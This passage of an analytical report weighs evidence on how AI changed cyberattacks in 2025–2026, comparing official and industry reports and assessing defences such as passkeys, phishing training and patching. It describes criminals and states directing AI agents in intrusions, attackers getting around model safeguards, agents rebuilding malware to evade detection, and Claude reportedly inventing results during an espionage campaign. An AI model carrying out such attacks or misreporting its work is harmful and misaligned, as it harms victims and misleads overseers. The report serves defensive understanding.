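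Most hacktivists want publicity, so AI could help them more with their announcements than with their attacks. A model can translate a boast into Lithuanian or invent a document that a group then claims to have stolen. In a pro-Russian propaganda campaign called Operation Overload, Google found videos that probably used AI clones of real journalists' voices. A DDoS group did not run that campaign, however, and so far hacktivists have managed without such help. The group that claimed to have leaked files from the Lithuanian Military Academy used documents from public archives.

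Fewer attackers target industrial equipment, where they can do physical harm. In April 2025, hackers with links to Russia took control of a Norwegian hydropower dam and released water for several hours. In the Czech Republic, NÚKIB recorded a handful of hacktivist attacks on industrial systems, mostly on poorly secured devices reachable from the internet. AI could make such devices easier to find and operate, which would matter more than any improvement in DDoS attacks.

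### Comparing the groups

The groups also work together, so a gain for one can benefit another. According to the UK government, Russian intelligence services have had criminals collect information for them and have used logins stolen with Lumma Stealer, a criminal program that had at least 2,100 British victims in six months. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) also names "self-proclaimed hacktivist groups" and private companies as Russia's helpers. If AI lets criminals steal more logins, a state that uses those logins can attack more targets without using AI itself.

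Criminals appear to gain more in this comparison partly because extortion is easier to detect than espionage. A state can also run open models on its own computers, where no AI company can monitor how it uses them. The difference between what criminals and states gain from AI may therefore be smaller than the public record suggests.

| Group | Main uses of AI | Evidence | Effect on scale | Effect on complexity |
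|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice criminals | Fraud messages, fake accounts, simple code | Good for 2022–2025, from forum discussions | Moderate, mainly in fraud | Little or none |
| Skilled criminals | Routine coding; in 2026, agents that collect logins and steal data | Good, but the largest cases depend on one AI company's records | Large in the best-documented cases | Some, mostly from combining known methods faster |
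| State-backed actors | Research on targets and flaws, false identities, disguising malware, sorting stolen data | Good for China, Russia and North Korea; weak for Iran | Moderate, probably undercounted | Some, clearest in Chinese groups' use of agents; not needed for the Polish sabotage |
| Hacktivists | Possibly translation and propaganda | Very little | None visible in DDoS attacks | None visible |

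## Do other official and industry reports agree?

Other assessments of 2025 mostly agree with the CTAC analysts that AI made familiar attacks easier and quicker but created few new ones. Official warnings became much more urgent from June 2026, and several agencies now expect AI to increase attacks sharply. Many of these reports draw on the same few cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would provide.

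### European data on 2025

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published its *Threat Landscape 2026* in September, but like the CTAC report it covers 2025. ENISA (2026) found that DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of the recorded activity against EU countries and organisations, and unauthorised access 39.5%. CTAC's share for DDoS was 44.4%. The main target was also the same in both reports. Government accounted for 29% of CTAC's incidents, and public administration for 31.8% of ENISA's.

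These similarities only weakly confirm CTAC's findings. Three of CTAC's five countries belong to the EU, so some of the same attacks probably appear in both counts. ENISA also uses the channels, forums and leak sites where attackers announce their attacks, so hacktivists are probably as prominent in its data as in CTAC's. ENISA's 39.5% for unauthorised access is close to CTAC's 40.1% for ransomware only by coincidence, because the categories differ and nearly all of CTAC's ransomware victims were American.

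According to ENISA, attackers exploited software flaws in 60.4% of the cases of unauthorised access. This supports the CTAC analysts' view that software flaws are the main route, though only for intrusions. Phishing's 77.8% is its share of social engineering, so the higher figure does not mean that phishing was the more common way in.

ENISA devotes one sentence of its summary to attackers' use of AI in 2025, reporting that criminals, state-linked groups and propaganda networks continued to build it into their activities. It gives no number there and does not update the previous year's figure of 80% for phishing with AI. It reports growing support for phishing from ready-made kits and criminal services, which do not need AI.

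For the same year, CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, found that espionage and preparations for later attacks made up 38% of the activity it recorded, while ENISA puts espionage at 5.9%. ENISA's total includes a large number of DDoS attacks, whereas CERT-EU tracks activity that matters to the institutions and gets some of its information from trusted partners. Neither percentage measures how much espionage there was in Europe.

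CERT-EU also counted 174 groups active against the institutions and the organisations around them, up from 110 in 2024, but significant incidents fell from 15 to nine. Cybercrime's share of activity grew to 30%. CERT-EU thinks this was partly a real trend and partly a result of expanding its own monitoring with automation and AI. Defenders' use of AI can therefore make attacks appear more frequent.

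CERT-EU gives examples of attackers using AI but no totals. The examples include cloned voices, personalised phishing, deepfakes of officials and an AI agent that a group with reported links to China directed against 30 organisations. Tailored emails, which AI made much cheaper in the trials, fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to gain initial access. Attackers turned more to phone calls and to tricks such as ClickFix, in which a fake error message persuades someone to run the attacker's command. The number of tailored emails may not have fallen, since it would have stayed the same if total attempts grew by about a third.

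### A forecast from 2025

The British NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. It grades each judgement with terms such as "likely" and "almost certain", which stand for fixed ranges of probability. CTAC's report does not express the likelihood of its claims about AI as precisely.

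The content is similar, however. Britain's NCSC was almost certain that attackers already used AI for reconnaissance, research on software flaws, deceptive messages, basic malware and sorting stolen data. It thought AI would very probably increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods. The NCSC published this a third of the way through 2025, and CTAC later reached much the same conclusion about that year.

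The NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. This forecast has mostly held, since people still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the large intrusions of 2026. The agency was less accurate about who would benefit. It expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. But the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who ran some of the largest thefts with AI agents, were criminals using a commercial model. The NCSC had warned that skilled criminals would find ways around safeguards and that technical surprises were likely.

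The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) is a newer assessment that looks ahead to 2028. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports two predictions from the agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and it expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

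The NCSC had used a weaker term in June. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the agency's assessment that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The change in wording does not show that the NCSC became more confident, because the June assessment concerns widespread exploitation and the November forecast concerns a ransomware attack. A single attack would fulfil the November forecast, and "AI-powered malware" is nearly as vague as CTAC's "AI-assisted or agent-based malware".

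### The warnings of 2026

On 22 June 2026, ten days before NKSC publicised the CTAC report, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders. They said that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in "months, not years" (Five Eyes, 2026). That applies to any report on 2025 published in mid-2026, including CTAC's.

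At the start of the agencies' statement, Five Eyes leaders wrote that they expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence within months. They also warned that AI was making attacks easier to mount and shortening the time before attackers exploit a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*.

Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), is misleading. The agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, and seven months earlier Anthropic had described an espionage campaign run largely by AI agents. A larger change in what attackers and defenders could do was still to come.

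AI companies issued their own warning two months later. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that more than 100 people, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter published on 27 August. The signatories said time was limited to strengthen defences before attackers could use AI for sophisticated attacks on targets such as hospitals and technology firms. The letter is an appeal, so it should not count as additional data alongside the incident reports that some of the same companies publish.

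ENISA also issued a warning in November. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026), published on 10 November, attributes both claims in its title to the agency's latest report. These claims are much stronger than the agency's sentence on attackers' use of AI in 2025. The two assessments are compatible because AI models became far better at finding software flaws in spring 2026.

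The British NCSC's assessments developed similarly within a few weeks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter in its annual review, describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This is close to the NKSC director's statement, but with a stated level of confidence. In early December the agency published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title refers to capability, which can rise well before the number of attacks does.

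### Microsoft's figures

The *Digital Defense Report* by Microsoft (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026, so half of that period comes after the one CTAC covers. Microsoft has unusually broad data of its own, because its products screen 5.2 billion emails a day and run on a large share of the world's office computers.

Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine, reports Microsoft's claim that AI has cut from "days to minutes" the time attackers need after a break-in to find passwords, spread through the network and copy data. The best-documented intrusions were slower. Agents took about three hours to gain full control of one victim's cloud systems and just under ten hours to move through the company that Unit 42 helped. Microsoft's figure is believable for single steps, but whole operations are better measured in hours.

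The report also contains figures on how attackers get in:

| Way in | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Other social engineering | 15% | 7% |
| Flaws in internet-facing applications | 15% | 24% |

Coker describes the middle row as social engineering "overall", but 7% cannot include the 23% for phishing, so Microsoft must count the two separately. Their combined share rose from 22% to 30%. Some of the surge in phishing may therefore come from incidents that Microsoft would have classed as social engineering a year earlier. Coker writes that AI probably explains part of the growth in phishing and in the exploitation of flaws, but the percentages alone cannot show this.

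Microsoft found an increase in phishing, but CERT-EU saw tailored emails become less common. The findings may differ because CERT-EU counted attempts against one group of institutions in 2025, whereas Microsoft counted incidents among customers worldwide over a later period. Mass phishing could also grow while tailored phishing shrinks.

Microsoft's summary for security chiefs puts the time between disclosure and exploitation at less than ten days. It notes that between November 2025 and May 2026, CISA added more than 110 flaws to its list of those under attack, most of them within a week of disclosure. On VulnCheck's longer list, only 39% of the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026 had come under attack before publication or within 31 days after it. Both sets of figures can be right if CISA's list favours serious flaws that attackers exploit quickly, but then Microsoft's "less than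 ten days" does not describe exploited flaws in general.

Microsoft is more careful about autonomy. The summary describes a test in which two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company without human help, though nobody was defending the network. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately found that GPT-5.5 could complete the institute's own simulated attack, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In real attacks, Microsoft still saw few intrusions run by AI, and people meaningfully directed most of the complex ones.

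### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The highest estimate of AI's role came from an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to AI. Two of the four researchers belonged to a cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for the security company Safe Security.

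The paper's own table reveals how they got this number. It lists eight gangs and the number of attacks by each:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every attack by a gang they believed used AI, whether or not AI played a part in that attack.

The evidence that the gangs used AI was poor. For four gangs, which carried out three quarters of the attacks, the paper cites general overviews by CISA. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to such incidents, objected that CISA had not mentioned AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the source is a web page whose title is a prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period of the study. The source for Funksec is more relevant, a security company's article on the gang's alleged use of AI, but Funksec accounts for only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. Siegel and colleagues also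 present WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that followed fixed instructions, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The claim became stronger with repetition. The MIT group's own newsletter, CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025), said that 80% of ransomware attacks were "now powered by AI". In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a security news site, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the statistic was not theoretical and came from real-world data. The data did describe real attacks, but their link to AI was mostly an assumption.

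MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in late 2025 after widespread criticism, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, ridiculed its methods. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

### What the sceptics get right

In a passage that appears in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont also argued that companies responding to break-ins still see the same causes as before, mainly stolen passwords and unpatched edge devices. He concluded that ransomware using generative AI was "not a thing".

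His observation about causes still holds. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of the incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. The figures cover September 2025 to August 2026, including months when much better models were available. Microsoft's team of test attackers likewise found that most of the weaknesses it exploits in companies' account and access systems have nothing to do with AI. The usual problem is that people and programs have more access than they need.

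Researchers made narrower sceptical arguments in 2026. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no significant evidence on criminal forums that AI had turned novices into hackers. Garrity, at VulnCheck, argued that the hype about flaws found by Claude went beyond the evidence, because he could confirm attacks on only one of them. AI could still be useful to skilled attackers even if both arguments are right.

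The main reply to Beaumont is that how attackers got in is weak evidence of which tools they used. An investigator will record "exploitation of a known flaw" whether the attacker wrote the exploit, copied it or had a model write it, so AI could double the number of such attacks without changing the list of causes. Richard Horne, the head of the British NCSC, makes this argument when he warns of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He thinks AI lets attackers find and use long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale, but not that it has created new ways to attack.

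This reply answers one objection to the claim about AI but does not prove the claim, because the records would look just as familiar if AI had made no difference. Evidence for the claim has to come from other sources, such as the speed of an intrusion, the attacker's files or an AI company's logs. Such evidence now contradicts Beaumont's flat dismissal of AI ransomware, since JadePuffer's agent encrypted a database and left a ransom note in 2026. These attacks are still rare, so he remains right about typical ransomware attacks.

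### When several reports rely on one source

CERT-EU's example of an AI agent sent against 30 organisations comes, directly or indirectly, from Anthropic's account of November 2025. Microsoft uses the same case to mark the start of AI-run campaigns. Its named example of an autonomous attack outside the laboratory is JadePuffer, which Sysdig discovered. Most of the reports, European and American, rely on these two cases rather than first-hand observation, so they are not independent evidence of AI agents at work.

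A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a report has a 20% chance of being wrong about a case. If three teams investigated separately and made independent errors, the chance that all three were wrong would be:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If two of the reports only repeat the first, the chance is still 20%.

The attack on Polish energy facilities in December 2025 shows that the danger is real. CERT-EU's summary repeats the early attribution to Sandworm, which CTAC and two security companies also made. Britain and the EU later blamed the FSB's Center 16 instead. The British NCSC's review has the newer attribution but, as Constantin reports, repeats the government's doubtful claim that 500,000 people could have lost power.

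CTAC, the British NCSC and Microsoft all call AI a "force multiplier", but their use of the same term is not evidence that they measured the same effect.

Some of the evidence comes from separate investigations. Ukraine's response team and Google both examined the LAMEHUG malware, and Microsoft has seen other intrusions that share features with JadePuffer. The British tests of GPT-5.5 support the laboratory results, but they measure what a model can do rather than how often criminals use it.

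### Whose interests are involved?

Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Microsoft's report urges organisations to buy AI-based defences, which Microsoft sells. AI laboratories that warn a model could break into a hospital are also advertising the model's abilities, and the warning may help them argue for rules that suit them. But they risk lawsuits and tighter regulation by admitting that criminals use their products. Agencies also benefit when governments take the threat seriously. Martin reports that the British NCSC's plans include a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses, and a further £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents.

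These interests do not make the claims false, and excluding everyone who has them would leave almost no evidence. But statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve particular weight. One is Microsoft's statement that there are still few AI-run attacks, since it would sell more if it reported many. Another is Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results during the espionage campaign. The ransomware paper's conclusion, by contrast, suited the company that co-wrote it, and nobody could check how the researchers had identified AI.

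### Where the reports agree and differ

The assessments differ most in what they rest on and how firmly they speak.

| Source | Period | Basis | Confidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, September 2026 | 2025 | Recorded incidents in the EU | Certain that attackers use it, no estimate of how much in its summary |
| CERT-EU | 2025 | Activity against EU institutions and their partners | Certain about examples, no totals |
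| NCSC, May 2025 | Forecast to 2027 | Secret and public sources | Graded for each judgement |
| Five Eyes | Outlook from June 2026 | Joint judgement of five countries' agencies | Very firm about a change within months |
| Open letter | Outlook from August 2026 | Joint judgement of over 100 signatories | Firm about the danger, "soon" for the date |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | Its own data and other companies' cases | Firm on speed, cautious on autonomy |

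The reports with incident data agree that attackers still rely on known flaws, stolen logins and deception, but none of them measures what share of attacks used AI. The British NCSC and Microsoft also agree with CTAC that AI mainly improves existing methods. That view has therefore held up better than CTAC's remark, which covers only 2025, that AI-driven crime was less active than predicted.

The reports disagree about whether the expected wave of attacks has begun. Martin writes that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Google's September data show a two-thirds rise in the monthly average for exploitation. But the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled between January and August, so exploitation may have grown quickly and still lagged behind discovery.

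Microsoft and the British NCSC also differ on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Microsoft believes attackers are benefiting first. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them, but only if they invest and act. The two views are compatible if attackers can adopt a new model in a day while a hospital needs months to replace an old server.

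## Do the recommended defences work against faster attacks?

Most measures NKSC recommends still work when attackers use AI, because few depend on the attacker being slow or clumsy. The weakest is teaching staff to recognise deceptive emails, which hardly reduced clicks in the largest trials. Prompt patching remains essential, but it comes too late when attackers exploit a flaw within hours.

The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania (NKSC) gives somewhat different advice in the CTAC report than it gives the public. In the report, it tells security specialists to remove default passwords, require multi-factor authentication for administrators, collect logs in one place and look regularly for forgotten systems. The closing note adds patching and information sharing. On the day NKSC publicised the report, Lrytas published simpler advice for organisations: update software, use multi-factor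 authentication, monitor publicly accessible systems and help staff recognise fraud. LRT also mentioned cloud security.

The analysts' recommendations don't include training ordinary employees against phishing, although they describe phishing in their summary as the main way attackers get in. Neither the report nor the news coverage includes specific advice against DDoS attacks, the most common incidents in CTAC's data.

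| Defence | How it stops or slows an attack | Does AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | An attacker cannot log in with a password from the manual | No, though AI can help find devices that still have one |
| Multi-factor authentication | A stolen password is not enough to log in | Codes somewhat, passkeys very little |
| Prompt updates | They remove the flaw | They still work, but there may be less time to install them |
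| Monitoring of internet-facing systems | The owner finds exposed machines and can close them | Attackers can search faster, but so can owners |
| Central logs | Intruders find it harder to erase their traces | Faster intrusions leave less time to react |
| Staff awareness | People ignore or report a deceptive message | Yes, because clumsy writing no longer gives it away |
| Information sharing | Others can block the same attacker | Partly, because AI agents can quickly change malware |

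### Passwords, codes and passkeys

Manufacturers set default passwords at the factory, often using the same one for every device of a model. Changing the password takes minutes, and AI does not usefully help an attacker guess a long random replacement. But owners often leave the default in place, as they did at the Polish wind and solar farms.

The analysts also advise storing passwords in a password manager instead of in documents or scripts. This has become more important now that attackers use AI agents to search apps and code for passwords.

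Multi-factor authentication, which often uses a six-digit code from a phone, stops an attacker who has only a bought or stolen password. The analysts recommend it for administrators, which is too narrow. The attackers in the property register theft used two employees' email accounts, and nothing in the published findings suggests that either employee was an administrator.

Attackers can steal a login code and use it before it expires. The victim follows a link to a fake login page, which passes everything they type to the genuine site. When the genuine site requests a code, the fake page does too, and the attacker forwards the victim's answer in time to log in as the victim. CERT-EU reports that such "adversary-in-the-middle" attacks became more prominent in 2025. AI can make the email that links to the fake page more convincing, or keep a victim talking on the phone until they read out the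 code.

A passkey prevents this because the user has no code to give away. It consists of two mathematically linked keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's phone, computer or hardware key. A hardware key is a small device that usually plugs into a USB port. At each login the site sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

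The browser and the device also check the site's address, so a passkey created for a bank's genuine address doesn't work on a lookalike with one letter changed, even if the victim is fooled. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because each login uses a different number. CERT-EU therefore recommends phishing-resistant authentication. The CTAC analysts don't distinguish it from codes, and neither did NKSC's July advice, at least as the two news sites reported it.

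Passkeys would not have prevented the Salesforce thefts of 2025, because the employees were on a genuine Salesforce page when they connected the attackers' application. Companies can prevent this kind of attack by letting only administrators approve new applications and by limiting how much data one account can export.

A passkey also gives little protection if the site still accepts a text-message code as a fallback, or if the help desk resets accounts for anyone who sounds believable, which is easier with voice cloning.

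### Can staff learn to spot phishing?

The best evidence comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups saw training material whenever they clicked a phishing link, while the control group saw only an error page.

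On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The topic of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked in a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to the holiday policy. Training made almost no difference for the holiday email, with 31.0% of the control group clicking and an average of 30.8% across the trained groups. The effect of topic is discouraging because AI makes it easier to find one that suits each recipient.

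An attacker often needs only one person to click. Suppose a company has 20 employees who decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the result is:

1 − 0.917²⁰ = 82%

Training failed partly because few people paid attention to it. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. People who avoided a phishing email got no training from it, yet 56% of all employees clicked at least once over the eight months. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently someone had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course and how likely they were to click.

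Interactive lessons may work better. Among employees who received them, those who completed a lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who did not. However, people who choose to finish a lesson may already be more careful.

Two other large studies were also unfavourable to training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that voluntary training after a click did not help people recognise later phishing emails. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a similar test with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and also found that training did not work.

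*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 mostly European companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share who fell for an email dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

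This study had no untrained group, and the companies used 31 different emails with success rates from 0% to 36%, so the later emails may simply have been less tempting. Even so, compulsory training may well work better than a page people can close.

Tóth and colleagues also emphasise that about 70% of the people who fell for one email did not do so again. That is what one would expect even if nobody learned anything. About 5.1% of the emails succeeded overall, so someone with five emails still to come would avoid all of them with a probability of:

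0.949⁵ = 77%

Training can even backfire. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 19,341 university employees from 2016 to 2020. They estimate that clicking a simulated link and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This may be because people learn that a click has no bad consequences. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious email, or addressed the emotions and mental shortcuts the attacker had exploited, largely removed the effect.

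Reporting suspicious emails is probably a better goal for training than never clicking on them. One early report lets the security team delete the email from everyone else's inbox, even if some colleagues were fooled.

NKSC is right that even professional-looking messages may come from AI, but this advice gives people little to act on. Genuine companies also use AI to write emails, so knowing that AI wrote one doesn't show whether the request is honest. Checking the request itself is more useful. An accountant who receives new bank details can call the supplier on a number already on file, and the company can require a second person to approve the change. These checks work against both flawless emails and cloned voices.

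The Lithuanian defence ministry still relies heavily on awareness. Its guide for small and medium-sized firms, *Kibernetinis saugumas ir verslas. Ką turėtų žinoti kiekvienas įmonės vadovas?* (2026) ("Cybersecurity and business. What should every company head know?"), treats security as every employee's responsibility and calls for regular education. Teaching people how to report and verify requests is worthwhile, but nothing in the trials suggests that it can replace technical protection.

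### Which flaws should organisations fix first?

Security teams have more to patch than before. Microsoft fixed 20 critical and 212 high-severity flaws in Windows in August 2026, according to CSIRT.SK's *Mesačný prehľad kritických zraniteľností August 2026* (2026), a monthly overview from a Slovak government response team. NKI's *Nemzetközi IT biztonsági sajtószemle 2026. 35. hét* (2026), a Hungarian press review, reports that the developers of Spring had fixed more than 200 flaws by late August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Spring is a toolkit that programmers build into other applications, so many users must wait for the maker of their application to adopt the fix.

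Few organisations can install every patch at once, and attackers exploit only a tiny share of disclosed flaws. A team therefore gets much more protection from the same work if it starts with the flaws attackers are already exploiting. CISA's catalogue is the best-known list of these flaws.

The catalogue's drawback is that it lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. In June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to stop basing their patching mainly on the catalogue and to use broader measures of risk, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CISA Issues Binding Operational Directive to Change Federal Government's Vulnerability Management Approach* (2026), an automated briefing from a security company.

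The change makes sense if exploitation is getting faster. For example, a new flaw in a firewall that anyone on the internet can reach should be fixed before an older flaw, already on the list, in a program on an isolated computer. This is true even if nobody has exploited the new flaw yet.

Patching known flaws also works against AI agents. A bulletin from Tennessee Tech, an American university, describes an attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run autonomous attacks. Unit 42 found that the attacks targeted internet-facing systems with flaws that already had public exploits. The attacks would have failed against an organisation that had installed the patches.

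### What if there is no time to patch?

When attacks begin within hours, as with the React2Shell flaw, a team can still do a good deal before it has installed the patch.

An organisation can reduce its exposure, preferably before an attack. Many devices have an administration page that only a few employees need, and there is seldom a good reason to make it reachable from the whole internet. The analysts recommend searching regularly for forgotten systems and removing unused ones. Once a system is removed, nobody has to patch it before attackers can use AI to write an exploit.

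The team can also isolate or disconnect a vulnerable device. After the break-in at F5, CISA issued an emergency directive to patch or disconnect the company's devices. Disconnecting a device that directs traffic can temporarily shut down a public service, so managers should decide beforehand who may order it. If the device has to stay online, separating it from the rest of the network limits how far an intruder can get.

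Temporary blocking rules are less disruptive. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and discards those that resemble a known attack. Cloudflare's rules against React2Shell worked this way and helped protect customers who had not yet patched. But attackers may find a version of the request that still works and gets past the rule, and AI can help them try many. Such a rule can give a team some days to install the patch, but the patch is still needed.

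A patch does not remove an intruder who got in before the team installed it, so the team also has to check its logs, look for unfamiliar accounts and replace any passwords the device may have exposed.

All this is harder for small organisations. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *Faster AI attacks call for greater resilience* (2026) that small and medium-sized companies with older systems or less advanced security may be especially vulnerable. It still recommends mostly familiar measures, including patching, monitoring and preparing for incidents. A small firm can also move a service to a cloud supplier, which then installs the patches. But the firm then depends on the supplier's security, and one break-in at a supplier can affect hundreds of customers, as happened with Miljödata in Sweden.

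### Logs, alerts and shared warnings

Central logs are copies of each system's records that an organisation keeps in a separate place. An intruder who controls a firewall can delete the firewall's own records but would need another break-in to delete the copies. Logs help stop an attack only if someone notices the suspicious entry and acts on it in time. In 2026 AI agents completed some intrusions in a few hours, and an alert that arrives on Friday evening is of little use against an attack that fast if nobody reads it until Monday.

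AI can help sort the alerts. 15min's *Kibernetinės atakos kaip adata šieno kupetoje* ("Cyberattacks like a needle in a haystack") reports that the telecoms company Telia's network registers several hundred thousand signs of potentially dangerous activity every day. Checking 300,000 of them at ten seconds each would take a person 833 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts.

Even an accurate sorting tool produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose 30 of the 300,000 signals come from real attacks, and the tool catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on about 3,030 signals, and the share of real attacks among them is:

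30 ÷ 3,030 = 1%

This is far better than checking everything by hand, but analysts still have a lot to review. Letting such a tool shut down accounts by itself is risky, because most of the people affected would be innocent. A sensible compromise is to automate steps that are easy to undo, such as asking a user to log in again, and leave drastic steps to people.

Attackers can also try to mislead automated detection systems. The CTAC analysts expect them to manipulate the data these systems rely on, but make this prediction only about services that verify people's identity or age.

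When organisations share information about an attacker they have detected, others can search for the same attacker. AI makes some of this information go out of date sooner. The Russian-linked group had agents rebuild its malware until security products missed it, which could make a shared description of the old version useless. Warnings about an attacker's methods stay useful for longer. A company that knows criminals are calling IT staff about an urgent Salesforce fault can prepare for the next call, whatever number or voice the caller uses.

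### Do defenders gain more from AI?

Software makers have a large advantage over attackers when using AI to find flaws, because they have the complete source code, can search it before release, and can fix a flaw once for every customer. AI models can also draft the fix and test whether it breaks anything. If makers find most flaws before release, attackers will have fewer to exploit and users will have fewer patches to install.

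Programs already in use are a harder problem. *Kybersää Heinäkuu 2026* (2026), a monthly overview from Finland's cybersecurity centre (Kyberturvallisuuskeskus), attributes the year's rise in serious vulnerabilities mainly to AI-based searches for flaws. Finding a flaw helps only after the maker has confirmed and fixed it and the user has installed the patch.

Suppose a maker needs 60 days to prepare a fix and users take 43 days to install it, which was the median in Verizon's latest study:

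60 + 43 = 103 days

If AI cuts the first part to 10 days, the total falls to 53. But the flaw becomes public only when the maker releases the patch, so users are still exposed for 43 days to attackers who have read the announcement. Makers will also release more patches, which could lengthen the queue. In the short run, AI that finds flaws may therefore help attackers more than defenders wherever patching is slow. Cloud services are less affected because the supplier can update everyone at once, while each owner of a firewall or an industrial device has to update it separately.

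AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest cyber models. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, concluded in *Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti* (2026) that the model could find, verify and exploit even unknown flaws on a large scale, far more effectively than older models. The agency considered misuse by attackers a matter of time.

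Anthropic kept a version of this policy when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It said the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This should help if the organisations with access repair widely used software before attackers get a comparable model. There was no known malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos by September, which is encouraging, though a company can report only the misuse it detects. Criminals could steal an approved organisation's login, as they have done with other AI services, or find a way around Fable's safeguards. They could also wait for another developer to release an equally capable model with fewer restrictions.

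A municipality or small hospital is unlikely to use Mythos itself, but it benefits when its suppliers do, provided it installs their patches. Organisations that already patch quickly therefore gain the most from the head start.

### NKSC's appeal to Lithuanian organisations

On 2 August 2026, a month after publicising the CTAC report, NKSC urged Lithuanian organisations to better protect their systems. LRT's *Augant kibernetinėms grėsmėms, šalies organizacijos raginamos stiprinti sistemų apsaugą* (2026) ("As cyber threats grow, the country's organisations are urged to strengthen system protection"), an article from the news agency ELTA, linked the appeal to advances in AI and to increasingly dynamic and complex attacks.

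Lrytas' *NKSC* (2026) reported on 4 October that about 40 public-sector organisations had not started to implement cybersecurity measures already required by law, down from more than 70 in June. The biggest obstacles were shortages of staff and money. Changing default passwords and disconnecting unused systems take little of either, so these organisations could start with those steps.
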